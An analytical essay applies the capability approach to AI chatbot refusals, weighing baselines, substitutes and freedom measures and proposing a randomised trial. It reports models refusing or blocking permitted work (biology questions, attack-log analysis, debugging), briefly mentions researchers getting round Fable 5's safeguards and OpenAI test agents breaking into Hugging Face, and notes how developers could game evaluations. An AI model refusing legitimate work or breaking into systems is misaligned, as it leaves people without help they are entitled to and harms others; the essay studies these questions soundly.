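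The results depend on her values and on where the minimums are set. If she could afford the clinic and cared only about her health, going there would be as good as using the chatbot, and Condition 2 would hold. But Nussbaum's list includes affiliation, which covers relationships with other people. If family time also had a minimum of 2, the weekly clinic trips would no longer meet every minimum, and the refusal would break Condition 1 even for a patient who could pay. Whoever sets the minimums therefore strongly influences which refusals count as serious wrongs.

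### Alternatives the user cannot reach

A chatbot that refuses a medical question may tell the user to see a doctor, but that advice is useful only to people who can see one. Ratti and Graves treat access to health care as a conversion factor that depends on other conversion factors, such as having insurance, a steady income and a clinic nearby.

Ratti and Graves discuss a widely used algorithm that estimated patients' health risks from past spending on their care. It wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than White patients who were equally sick. Ratti and Graves point out that spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care. They recommend that auditors of an AI tool ask which conversion factors its designers have assumed. The same question applies to a refusal policy that sends everyone to a doctor.

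A chatbot could in principle adapt its reply to what the user is able to do. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) tested how well models advise people whose options are limited. They wrote 400 messages from fictional people, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations and set in more than 80 regions. The messages never state the obstacle directly, so the model has to infer it. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that overlooks the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa.

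The hints were clear enough that people who knew the regions correctly recognised the situation in 94.5% of a random sample of 200 messages.

An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on whether they had understood the situation and on whether the person could act on their advice. Every model did worse on the second score, by 0.81 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice, while Claude Opus 4.8 got 4.15 and 3.63. The advice was also often risky, and no model averaged more than 3.1 on a similar scale for how safe it would be to follow.

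The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret, since a 4 may be easier to get for understanding than for usable advice. Real users can also explain their circumstances when a suggestion doesn't work for them, and Iranmanesh and colleagues studied advice in general, not refusals. Still, the weaker scores for usable advice are a reason not to assume that "see a doctor" gives the kidney patient an option she can use.

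### The limits of the model

The model describes a person's options at one moment, so applying it at the moment of a refusal would miss later effects. London and Heidari acknowledge that the choice of time span is an ethical question, and they leave it open. For the kidney patient, one unexplained report may make little difference, but a year of them could ruin her health. She might also learn to read the reports herself after the chatbot refuses, which would improve c.

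London and Heidari also treat a person's values as fixed. Suppose the patient gives up on free Saturdays and stops caring about them. Under Condition 2, applied with her new values, the refusal would seem to have taken nothing from her. Sen saw this problem in measuring well-being by satisfaction. Using v instead solves it only if v describes what she valued before she adapted.

The model covers only adults who are competent to make their own decisions. It does not say how to assess a refusal to a twelve-year-old, or to someone with advanced dementia. (London and Heidari do have separate tests for paternalism towards competent adults.)

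Another difficulty is that an option is either in Q or not, with no room for probabilities. The kidney patient's (3,3) depends on the chatbot reading her reports correctly. If it gets them badly wrong, following its advice could be as bad for her health as ignoring the reports, and a refusal might protect her. Chatbots may also refuse a question in one wording and answer it in another. Basu and López-Calva describe "fuzzy" versions of the capability approach, in which something can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. They also mention research that treats illiteracy as only a partial deprivation for people who live with someone who can read. Similarly, a patient whose sister is a nurse might keep part of what she loses when a chatbot refuses, but London and Heidari's conditions do not allow for partial losses.

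The conditions also don't measure the size of a loss. Condition 2 fails whether the patient loses ten minutes of her Saturday or the whole day. Condition 1 depends only on whether she still has an option that meets every minimum. The model applies to one person at a time. London and Heidari leave open how to rank the claims of different people, so the model doesn't determine whether her loss is worth accepting to protect someone else.

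London and Heidari want the model to give AI developers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They do not intend it for automated compliance checks, which they expect would raise both ethical and technical problems. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Heidari hopes to turn the framework into educational material for people who design AI systems.

Their caution seems right for refusals. To check the two conditions automatically, a chatbot would need to know the patient's income, her family life, her goals and what other help she could get. Collecting all this would seriously intrude on her privacy, and she might prefer the refusal. Even with complete information, the result would depend on whether the chatbot's help belonged among her options in the first place.

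## Loss compared with what

The argument that a restriction on an AI system reduces a user's freedom has three premises:

1. The help she can get from the system is part of what she can do.
2. The restriction removes that help.
3. Nothing else within her reach is as good for her purposes.

If all three are true, the restriction leaves her able to do less. Each is true in some cases and false in others.

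*Beneficent Intelligence* counts an AI system among a person's resources, which supports the first premise for a product already on sale. It is less clear that anyone's options include an answer the product has never given. Suppose a chatbot has blocked medical questions since it launched a month ago, and a patient asks it about her blood test. The chatbot refuses, but she could not have got the answer the day before either, so taken literally, the refusal removed nothing. To say that she lost something, we have to compare her options with those she would have had under some other arrangement.

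### Three baselines

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer was building. Claude Code found an oversight that one line of code would fix. The engineer let it go ahead, but Anthropic's safeguards stopped the work. Whether this was a loss depends on the baseline, the situation we compare the engineer's options with.

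One baseline is the engineer's situation without the assistant. The engineer might never have noticed the flaw. An experienced programmer who knows where a flaw is can probably write the missing line by hand. Compared with this baseline, the engineer gained, even though the assistant stopped halfway.

Another comparison is with the same tool without the restriction. An unrestricted assistant would have fixed the flaw, so the engineer lost something, though not much for a single line. The engineer loses more on another task they describe, checking whether criminals could adapt published attack code to use against the engineer's own services.

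The last baseline is the best policy the developer could have adopted at the time, so the loss depends on what Anthropic could have done. The company screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, because a narrower filter would miss more of the harmful ones. If no workable filter could have told the engineer from an intruder, the best policy would also have stopped the repair, and the engineer lost nothing by comparison. If Anthropic could easily have checked who controlled the product, the engineer did lose something. If the only safe alternative was to keep the model off the market, even a heavily filtered version was a gain.

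These baselines suit different questions. Comparing users' lives now with their lives before the tool shows whether the product has been worth having, but almost any useful product passes that test, even one with clumsy filters.

The unrestricted tool is the right comparison for measuring what a user loses to a restriction, provided we specify who else gets the unrestricted tool. If Anthropic lifted the filter for the engineer alone, the engineer could only benefit, but lifting it for everyone would give the same help to people who wanted to break into the engineer's product. Claude Fable 5 can be compared with a real model, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

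The best available policy is the most important baseline for assigning blame, because it shows whether the developer could have avoided the loss. It is also the hardest to establish, because the developer knows most about what was feasible and has a motive to say that no better policy was. Outside testing only partly solves this problem. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong. A filter that blocked every request would also be strong, so their assessment is little evidence of how many harmless requests Anthropic could have let through.

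### Declining to serve someone

A company might reply that declining to serve people takes nothing from them. A bakery that doesn't sell rye bread has not made its customers less free. They have everything they had before it opened, and they were never entitled to rye bread. On this view, Anthropic is no more obliged than a passing stranger to give the engineer a repair.

The reply takes life before the tool as the only baseline. It also confuses how large a loss is with who has a duty to prevent it. Suppose the only doctor in a remote village retires. Her patients now have to travel three hours, and some of them stop getting treatment. They have lost a great deal, yet she has done nothing wrong. If an official with a grudge had banned her from practising, the patients' loss would be the same size, but the official would have wronged them. The size of the loss depends on what the patients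 can still do, while whether anyone had a duty to prevent it depends on other facts, such as the doctor's contract and whether a health authority is responsible for the village.

A user may lose a lot when a developer doesn't answer a question, even though the developer may be right that it has no duty to answer. Nor does a large loss prove that the developer must answer, because the duty could fall on a government or on nobody.

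London and Heidari's two conditions for permissible interactions do not include this distinction. Read literally, they could forbid the doctor to retire. London and Heidari do consider entitlement in their account of coercion, where threatening to reduce someone's options is coercive only if the person making the threat has no independent right or prerogative to reduce them. For refusals, it seems best to use the two conditions to detect a loss and to settle the question of duty separately.

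The case for a duty is stronger when a developer has encouraged people to depend on its product, or when a few companies control something that most people need. London and Heidari worry about firms that run such "gateways", for example job sites that could demand private information from applicants by threatening to lock them out. Verified access raises a similar concern. According to techtipsy, Anthropic's programme for security work requires an identity document, takes several working days to respond, makes customers give up any exemption from its data retention rules, and may still turn them down. These are just the terms of one product if people can get the help in many other ways, but if they can't get it elsewhere, those who need it have little choice but to hand over their documents.

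### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, users lost access to two AI models they could already use. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

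The second premise is plainly true here, since by evening customers had lost an option they had that morning. The "no duty to serve" reply doesn't apply, because Anthropic wanted to provide the models and its customers wanted to use them, but the government intervened.

The loss was probably modest for most users, who had had access to Fable 5 for only three days and could still use Anthropic's other models. They were no worse off than on 8 June, before they had Fable 5, but compared with 11 June, when they had it, they went 19 days without the strongest model that had been available to them.

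The same order would have done more damage after three years than after three days, because people would have come to rely on the model. As people rely on a model, they tend to lose their alternatives to it. A small firm that hands its security checks to one model may cancel its other software, and its staff may get out of practice. If the model then disappears, the firm could end up worse off than if the model had never existed, in which case even a comparison with life before the model shows a loss.

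Security specialists thought they had more at stake than ordinary users. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw, which defenders use to understand and repair it. The specialists feared that developers would remove such abilities from their models to avoid punishment.

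For the tasks in Amazon's report, however, substitutes existed all along. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the single proof of concept in the report. Anthropic was arguing that the order had been unnecessary, so it had an interest in this result. The tests also don't show that weaker models could replace Mythos 5 on harder work.

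The company restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, as *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reported. But users got back slightly less than they had lost. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Some American organisations regained it after the government approved this on 26 June. In late July, Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that access was still limited to approved American organisations.

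### Open models as substitutes

The third premise, that the user has no equal substitute, often fails for people who can use open-weight models. A small comparison illustrates this. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe putting one research question to Claude and four open-weight models. The question was about a method that uses saponin, a soap-like chemical, to destroy the human cells in a patient's sample so that the DNA of any microbes is easier to read. They asked how saponin acts on cells and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

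Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, some twice at different effort settings, and each answer cost between 4 and 99 cents. Quick, a molecular biologist, graded these answers between 60% and 85%. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one of the two best in three and a half minutes for 5 cents.

Claude Opus 5, an older model from the same company, also answered, scoring 75% at a cost of $2.15. The open-weight models beat it only at their maximum effort setting. At the setting Opus 5 used, they scored between 60% and 75%. So the nearest substitute for Opus 5.5 may have been its predecessor, which needs no new software. Since Opus 5.5 never answered, we can't tell how much better its answer would have been.

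This was a single question, and Quick both wrote it and graded the answers. It shows that a good substitute existed for one specialist on one day. Constantinides also reports that Claude's filters are erratic. In one week, Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses.

A more urgent case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

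Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The substitute also had the advantage of keeping stolen passwords and attack data in-house. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted the company to a verified access programme.

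Hugging Face did the job it needed to do, so its lasting loss was small. It lost some time but did not report how much in its disclosure.

Several news sites reported that month that security researchers were leaving American models for open ones. These reports should count as one source, because *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) links to a TechCrunch article of 23 July, and Begeek appears to draw on the same interviews.

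The people interviewed also had different reasons. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained that the limits changed almost daily, even within the verified access programmes, and said this was driving serious researchers to models such as GLM. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense prefers local models for finding flaws because he doesn't want valuable secrets to leak from someone else's servers, so he might use them even if the commercial models never refused. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, uses AI only to understand code and build supporting tools. The interviews show that some researchers have switched, but not how many, or how many did so because of refusals.

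The programmer Daniel Fox Franke did switch because of them, according to Antipov (2026), in *«Унизительно»: исследователь послал GPT и Claude и раскрыл скрытую ошибку ядра Linux*. Franke was trying to find out why ripgrep, a text search program, kept crashing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse to help, but a separate classifier kept interrupting it, even after he limited the task to reading the source code and told the model not to reproduce the crash.

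Franke turned to two Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3 found the key evidence of an error in Linux, but then began drawing conclusions the evidence did not support. GLM-5.2 checked its work and fixed the weak parts. Franke is now confident that the error is real, though he has yet to prove that it causes these crashes. The substitutes helped him make substantial progress, but the work required both models and an expert who could tell when one was going wrong.

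### What switching takes

The price of switching depends on how a person runs the new model. Constantinides and Quick rented theirs through OpenRouter, an online service that offers many models, and the whole experiment cost them $4.59. Companies that can't send their data to an outside service face much higher costs because they need hardware to run the model themselves. GLM-5.2's licence is free, but Forkast puts the model at 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at one byte each, they would fill 744 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has.

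Cisco Talos, a security research group, warns that the necessary chips can take months to arrive and that few security teams have the staff to run such a system. It notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open models is its business. Firms can rent private capacity instead, but it is often scarce, and shared servers may have the filters they wanted to avoid. Talos has some interest in the subject because Cisco sells security products, but a hospital or small firm in the middle of an attack would still face these obstacles.

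Skill matters at least as much as money. Quick noticed that several models had repeated a doubtful claim from the published research. A patient asking an unfamiliar model about her medication could not check its answer this way. She may not know that open-weight models exist, and if she finds one, she has little basis for deciding whether to trust it. A five-cent answer may therefore be a much poorer substitute for her than it was for Quick.

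Some people could use verified access to get the original tool back, but they would have to give up some privacy. Franke did not qualify for OpenAI's programme for companies. He later learned of one for individuals but declined to join because he found the identity check humiliating. Antipov reports that Franke would accept the check only if he had no practical open alternative. Franke was choosing between two workable options, whereas a researcher with no open model good enough for her work would have to give up either her privacy or the work.

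Finally, whether a substitute exists depends on the date. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and only selected defenders could use it. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported strong abilities of the same kind in an open-weight model. The paper noted that this model could help both defenders and attackers, which also affects how much protection the original restriction still gives. A defender without access to Mythos Preview in April therefore had to wait about five months for something comparable. The delay may be tolerable for routine maintenance, but a substitute available in September doesn't help a company respond to a criminal attack in May.

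## Which losses matter, and how to measure them

A user who can't find a good substitute for a refused answer has lost something, but the loss may be unimportant. To decide which losses matter, somebody has to judge what is valuable in a human life. Nussbaum and Sen disagree about who should make that judgment.

### A fixed list or an open one

Nussbaum's list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason (planning one's own life); affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wants countries to guarantee a minimum level of each in their constitutions. Ratti and Graves quote her description of them as freedoms "so central that their removal makes a life not worthy of human dignity".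 Nussbaum (2014) explains that we see why each one matters by looking at lives that lack it. Sexual violence, for example, shows why the law should protect women's bodily integrity.

Sen has never listed the capabilities that matter in his approach. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argued that the relevant capabilities depend on the purpose, since a study of poverty may need different ones from a study of human rights. He wanted people to choose and weigh them through public discussion, and objected to any "fixed and final" list because people could not revise it as they learned more.

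*Operationalising the Capability Approach as an Outcome Measure in Public Health* describes how researchers in Glasgow chose which freedoms to measure. They cut a long questionnaire based on Nussbaum's list of capabilities to 18 questions, called OCAP-18. They dropped a question about whether anything prohibited people from using contraception, abortion or fertility treatment, because they thought reproductive choice mattered more in developing countries than in British public health work. Other researchers later adapted OCAP-18 for people with mental illness and added access to activities and employment.

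These changes fit Sen's view that a list should suit its purpose, but the dropped question shows the risk of tailoring a list. A team using OCAP-18 to review a chatbot's refusals could miss a refusal to discuss contraception, because no question covers it.

Asking people what matters to them can leave gaps too. ICECAP-A is a short capability survey for adults. Its developers interviewed 36 people about what was important in their lives and arrived at five capabilities: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains that the survey leaves out health because it separates the capabilities people value from the things that determine them, such as health and income. Political participation has no heading of its own either.

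The dispute may be smaller than it looks. In *The Development of Capability Indicators*, Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009) mention a review of some 40 lists by philosophers, psychologists and other social scientists that found them largely similar. Sen's alternative also relies on a prior commitment, since he treats public deliberation as valuable although no deliberation has produced that judgement, as Jansson (2015) points out in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*.

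Combining the two approaches seems reasonable for refusals. Nussbaum's headings can serve as a checklist, so nobody overlooks a whole area of life. The people affected can then discuss what the minimum in each area requires and which other purposes deserve attention. A developer should not do this alone, because it would be setting the standard for its own product.

### People who have learned to want little

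Letting the people affected decide which losses matter raises the problem of adaptive preferences. People who have long gone without something, like Sen's landless labourers, may stop wanting it, so they may not mention it when asked what matters to them.

Suppose a chatbot has refused all of a woman's questions about contraception for a year, and she now says she doesn't care whether it answers. She may have a good doctor or no more questions, or she may have given up.

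Overriding a person's own answers would be risky, because an evaluator could mistake a choice for a deprivation. Nussbaum gives examples of people who knowingly turn something down, such as those who give up leisure for their work or choose celibacy (cited in Al‐Janabi 2017, *Do capability and functioning differ?*).

Comparing people's answers with outside facts helps only a little. The Glasgow researchers asked people how long they expected to live and compared the replies with official life tables for their age and sex. People on low incomes expected to die well before the tables indicated. This could be pessimism or a realistic expectation, since poor people tend to die younger and the tables were not adjusted for income. The researchers also considered having policymakers or health professionals judge the value of each capability, but they admit that this conflicts with efforts to give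 patients more say.

A developer can also test for adaptation by lifting the refusal. The chatbot could start answering questions about contraception and tell the woman so. If she asks one within a week, her indifference was probably adaptation. If she doesn't, the test is inconclusive, since she may have nothing to ask or may still expect a refusal.

### One question from three people

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how quickly an insulin overdose takes effect, and it refuses all three. One is arguing with a friend about the plot of a film. Another has spent six years on a crime novel that depends on the answer. The third has diabetes, lives alone and thinks he has just injected his dose twice.

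The loss is trivial for the man arguing about the film. The novelist loses something important to her life plan (the goals and values that make up her idea of a good life) unless she can find a doctor willing to advise her. For the man with diabetes, the answer could decide whether he gets help in time, so his basic threshold for health is at stake. He loses less if he knows he should call an ambulance and can do so.

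The chatbot can't sort these three requests by their wording, which is identical. Nussbaum's headings don't separate them either. An argument about a film falls under play, which is on her list, but a man with many other ways to enjoy his evening is far above any minimum for play. An evaluator has to know who is asking, why, and what else the person could do.

The basic threshold picks out the most urgent cases. It is less useful for comparing the others, such as the novelist's loss with that of a student who can't finish a thesis. Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought basic capabilities were more relevant to setting a cut-off point for poverty than to ranking living standards.

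### Four ways to compare sets of options

Economists have proposed several ways to compare whole sets of options. An invented case shows how they differ. A care worker's employer has underpaid her, and she wants to recover the money and stay on good terms with people at work. Each of her options gets a score for each goal, with money first:

- With a chatbot's help, she can file a legal claim online (6,2).
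- She can file the same claim on paper, also with the chatbot's help, but postage and copying cost a little money (5,2).
- The chatbot can help her write a firm but friendly message to her manager (4,5).
- She can wait and hope that the payroll office corrects the mistake (1,6), for which she needs no help.

The developer is considering two restrictions. A ban on legal claims would remove both ways of filing. A ban on messages that pressure a named person would remove the message to her manager. She could not do any of these three things without the chatbot.

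**Counting.** The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to measure freedom of choice this way. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) names the axioms, which amount to the following:

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
2. Strict monotonicity: two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
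3. Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof starts from the first axiom, which implies that the care worker is as free with only the online claim as with only the message. If waiting is added to both sets, they still offer equal freedom, by independence. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. By strict monotonicity, the online claim and the message together offer more freedom than the online claim alone, and independence extends this to larger sets, so freedom depends only on the number of options.

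By this measure, the ban on claims is worse for her because it removes two options, while the ban on messages removes one. But the two options it removes are nearly the same. Pattanaik and Xu raised this difficulty themselves and later added measures of how similar options are. The independence axiom is the doubtful one, because a paper form adds a lot to a set that contains only the message but almost nothing to a set that contains the online form.

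Another measure is the value of the best option in the set. If the care worker gives both goals equal weight and adds up the scores, the message is best, with 9 points. By this measure, she loses nothing under the ban on claims, while the ban on messages leaves her with the online claim, worth 8. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, observes that alternatives a person would not choose have no value on this ranking. Sen rejected that view in his 1987 lecture.

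**Flexibility.** Options that the care worker doesn't need today may become useful if her plans change. The economist David Kreps built a measure on this idea in 1979. Suppose she has a 50% chance of leaving her job, in which case she will care only about the money. With all four options, her best score is 6 if she leaves and 9 if she stays, for an average of 7.5. The ban on claims lowers the average to 6.5, because the message would recover less money if she left. The ban on messages lowers it only to 7. But if her chance of leaving were below one in three, the ban on messages would lower the average more.

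**The compromise method.** Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, wanted a measure that takes account of both the variety of a person's options and how much she values them. For a set of options A, they define it as

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

where the integral covers every point a that is no better than some option in A. To apply it to the care worker, draw her options on a graph, with money on the horizontal axis and good terms on the vertical. Each option covers the rectangle between itself and the zero corner, and any area where rectangles overlap counts once. The function v gives the value of each point to her, here the sum of the two scores. The function φ expresses her attitude to freedom, and in the simplest version it leaves v unchanged. The measure adds up the value of all the points in the covered area.

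With all four options, the total is 120. The ban on claims lowers it to 96 and the ban on messages to 66. The paper form doesn't change the total because its rectangle lies inside the online form's.

| Measure | All four options | After the ban on claims | After the ban on messages | Worse restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 4 | 2 | 3 | Ban on claims |
| Best option | 9 | 9 | 8 | Ban on messages |
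| Flexibility | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 | Ban on claims |
| Compromise | 120 | 96 | 66 | Ban on messages |

Neither ban is a gain on any of the measures. But the measures give different results on whether the ban on claims is a loss for her at all and on which ban is worse, so a developer who publishes only one of these numbers is taking a side on those questions.

Part of the disagreement is about which preferences to consider. Foster's own measure, effective freedom, uses a collection of possible preferences instead of a single one. The measure can produce either the best-option ranking or the counting ranking, depending on which preferences the collection contains.

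The compromise method has clear advantages over counting. It ignores near-copies that are worse in some way, and a new option raises the total if it opens up combinations that were out of reach. But the results depend on φ. In an example from Fayard and colleagues with three sets of options and three versions of φ, a different set ranks first under each version. They leave how to find out a person's φ to future work.

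The method also requires a single scale of value, v, on which the person can compare all possible lives. Fayard and colleagues concede that this may not always be possible. *Beneficent Intelligence* avoids such a scale, partly because of the Kantian view that respect for people rules out trading some of their interests for material gain.

The total also depends on where the scores start. If the care worker's scores started at 0 instead of 1, waiting would score (0,5). Its rectangle would have no area, so a woman who could only wait would get a total of zero, however good her relations at work.

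Finally, Fayard and colleagues assume that an option adds nothing if another is at least as good in every respect. Their example is going to work on one leg when you can walk there normally. The assumption is convincing only if the scores cover everything that matters. On a scale that includes only nutrition, fasting is worse than eating, so taking away the choice to fast would count as no loss to a religious person. Anyone using the mathematics therefore still has to decide which capabilities belong on the list.

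### What people did and what they could have done

All four measures assume we know what the care worker could do, but researchers mostly have records of what people did. The Glasgow Centre for Population Health (2008) gives this as one reason why few studies have applied the capability approach. If the care worker lets the matter drop, a chat log looks the same whether she preferred to avoid conflict or couldn't manage the form.

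Anand and colleagues dealt with this by asking people why they didn't do something. They matched Nussbaum's ten capabilities with more than 60 questions, many of them new. In February 2005, 1,048 people in the United Kingdom completed the survey online, which took about 20 minutes. They were asked whether they normally had at least a week's holiday away from home each year. People who couldn't afford one counted as lacking the capability, while those who went or didn't want to go counted as having it. The researchers also separated vegetarians from people who couldn't afford meat or fish.

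The results depend on which reasons count as obstacles. Anand and colleagues did not count lack of time as an obstacle, so a woman with two jobs and no free week would count as able to take a holiday. They did the same for people who couldn't move home because the council was unlikely to rehouse them. An evaluation of refusals should count lack of time as an obstacle, since the main effect of a refusal is often that a task takes hours longer.

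Many of the questions also recorded functionings, such as how often people used their imagination. The Glasgow researchers removed several of these and reworded others for OCAP-18. For example, the earlier version asked people whether they respected and valued those around them, while OCAP-18 asked whether they were able to. The researchers also asked their last interviewees whether they valued the ability or the achievement more. The interviewees strongly favoured being able to express their views over actually expressing them, and being able to influence local decisions over actually doing so. Only 18 people gave these interviews, but their answers suggest that a chatbot's refusal to discuss politics could matter to people who would never have asked it to.

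Asking people what they are able to do works only if they can distinguish that from what they actually do. The ICECAP-A questionnaire relies on this distinction. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that the questionnaire uses phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have", with four levels for each of its five areas. Al‐Janabi changed it to ask people both what they were able to do and what they actually did, and got usable answers from 943 people in the United Kingdom, all relatives of someone who had had meningitis.

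About a third of those who answered every question reported a gap in at least one area. The gap was most common for achievement (17.1%) and least common for attachment (8.3%). Across all pairs of answers, ability exceeded action in 12% and the two were equal in 86%. In the other 2%, people claimed to do more than they were able to, which is logically impossible. So some people distinguish ability from action, but it is unclear whether the rest were using all their opportunities or had simply given the same answer twice.

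In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) had 34 people think aloud while they completed the original ICECAP-A. They found errors in only 6 of 170 answers and signs of difficulty in another 10. Most participants understood that the questions were about what they could do, but several were puzzled when asked how much love and friendship they "can have". One wondered whether it meant how much he was worthy of, then answered according to how much he had. A pensioner found it awkward to say whether he could "achieve and progress" at his age. He may have been realistic about his prospects or have adapted to low expectations.

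ICECAP-A is probably too broad to detect the effect of most refusals. A novelist whose chatbot won't discuss poisons would hardly change her answer about achievement in her life as a whole. It would be better to ask about her particular purpose, in this case whether she could find out what she needed for the book and how hard that was.

### A proposed evaluation

This evaluation is a proposal, and no published study appears to have carried it out. It combines a randomised trial with basic thresholds, people's own goals and the question of why someone did not do something. Medical researchers have already used a capability survey in a randomised trial of a treatment for knee pain (*A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*).

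The unit of analysis would be a person with a goal, rather than a prompt as in most refusal tests. Researchers would recruit people who each want to get something done in the next two months, such as contesting a bill, understanding a diagnosis or finishing a chapter. They would recruit from the general public as well as from chatbot users, to include people who have stopped asking chatbots for help. At the start, they would record what each person wants to achieve, by when, why it matters to her, and how she would do it without a chatbot. If she later says she never cared much about the bill, they could compare this with her earlier answer.

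Before the trial, a panel that includes ordinary users would set a basic threshold for each area. For health, the threshold might be knowing how to take one's medicines safely. The panel would work through Nussbaum's headings to avoid missing an area.

A computer would then randomly assign each person to one of two versions of the same chatbot, one with a stricter refusal policy than the other. Both policies would have to be safe enough for public release, so the trial would not involve help with dangerous tasks. Both versions would direct people to emergency services when necessary, and everyone could also use any other source they liked. People who seek out a less restricted chatbot may be more skilled or determined than others, which could make a comparison without random assignment misleading. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference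 in results to the policy.

Whenever the chatbot refused, or a person decided not to ask, the researchers would record what she did instead, how many hours and how much money it took, and what she gave up for it. People may name alternatives that don't work, such as a clinic with no appointments available. To check this, the researchers could ask a random tenth of participants to try the alternative they had named, record what it cost them and reimburse them.

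After two months, the researchers would find out whether each person had achieved her purpose. If she hadn't, they would ask why, as Anand and colleagues did, but would count lack of time as an obstacle along with lack of money. Someone who dropped her complaint because she couldn't understand the form has probably lost something, while someone who dropped it because the company apologised has not. This method measures capability indirectly and depends on honest answers.

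The results should include the number of people below each basic threshold. Suppose 12% of people under the looser policy and 15% under the stricter one don't know how to take their medicines safely. The stricter policy then leaves 30 more people in every thousand below the threshold. The trial could not identify these 30, because nobody experiences both policies. The figure is also a net result, since the looser policy may have helped 40 people in every thousand to take their medicines safely and misled 10 others with wrong answers.

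A person just below the threshold would count the same as one far below it, so the researchers should also report how far people fall short. Fayard and colleagues describe a method by the economists Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu that could help. It scores a person's options by their distance from a reference point, such as a poverty line, and gives a negative score to someone who can't reach that point.

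An average can hide who bears the loss. If people lose half an hour each on average under the stricter policy, everyone may have lost half an hour, which is a nuisance, or 50 people in every thousand may have lost ten hours each and the others nothing. The report should therefore also show the spread, for example how much time the slowest 5% needed under each policy.

### Cost, gaming and false precision

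To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 15% at the usual significance level, such a trial would need about 2,000 people in each of its two groups. At $100 a person, it would cost $400,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but most university teams could not. Detecting the same difference within a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the participants would take about 40,000 people in total, unless researchers recruited extra people from that subgroup.

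The people with the most to lose may also be the hardest to reach, because people who struggle with forms are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. The Glasgow researchers sent extra questionnaires to deprived areas because they expected fewer replies there. Even so, fewer than one in five of the households they wrote to in the final round replied.

Results would also go out of date quickly, since a developer may change its model or filter within the two months. Information about people's next-best routes should last longer, because clinics and legal advice services change more slowly than chatbots. Researchers could therefore study those routes once in detail and then run smaller trials on a few high-stakes purposes.

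Both developers and users would have reasons to game the evaluation. A developer could choose purposes for which good substitutes exist, argue for low thresholds, or loosen its filter for accounts that seem to belong to the trial. It could also make the chatbot mention a helpline in every refusal, so that everyone appears to have another route. Participants might exaggerate their losses if they thought this would lead to fewer restrictions. An outside body should therefore choose the purposes and thresholds, and withhold the list of participants from the developer. Testing the routes named in refusals would reveal any helpline that never answers. Exaggeration would be harder to detect, although evaluators could compare the hours participants report with those of other people who tried the same route.

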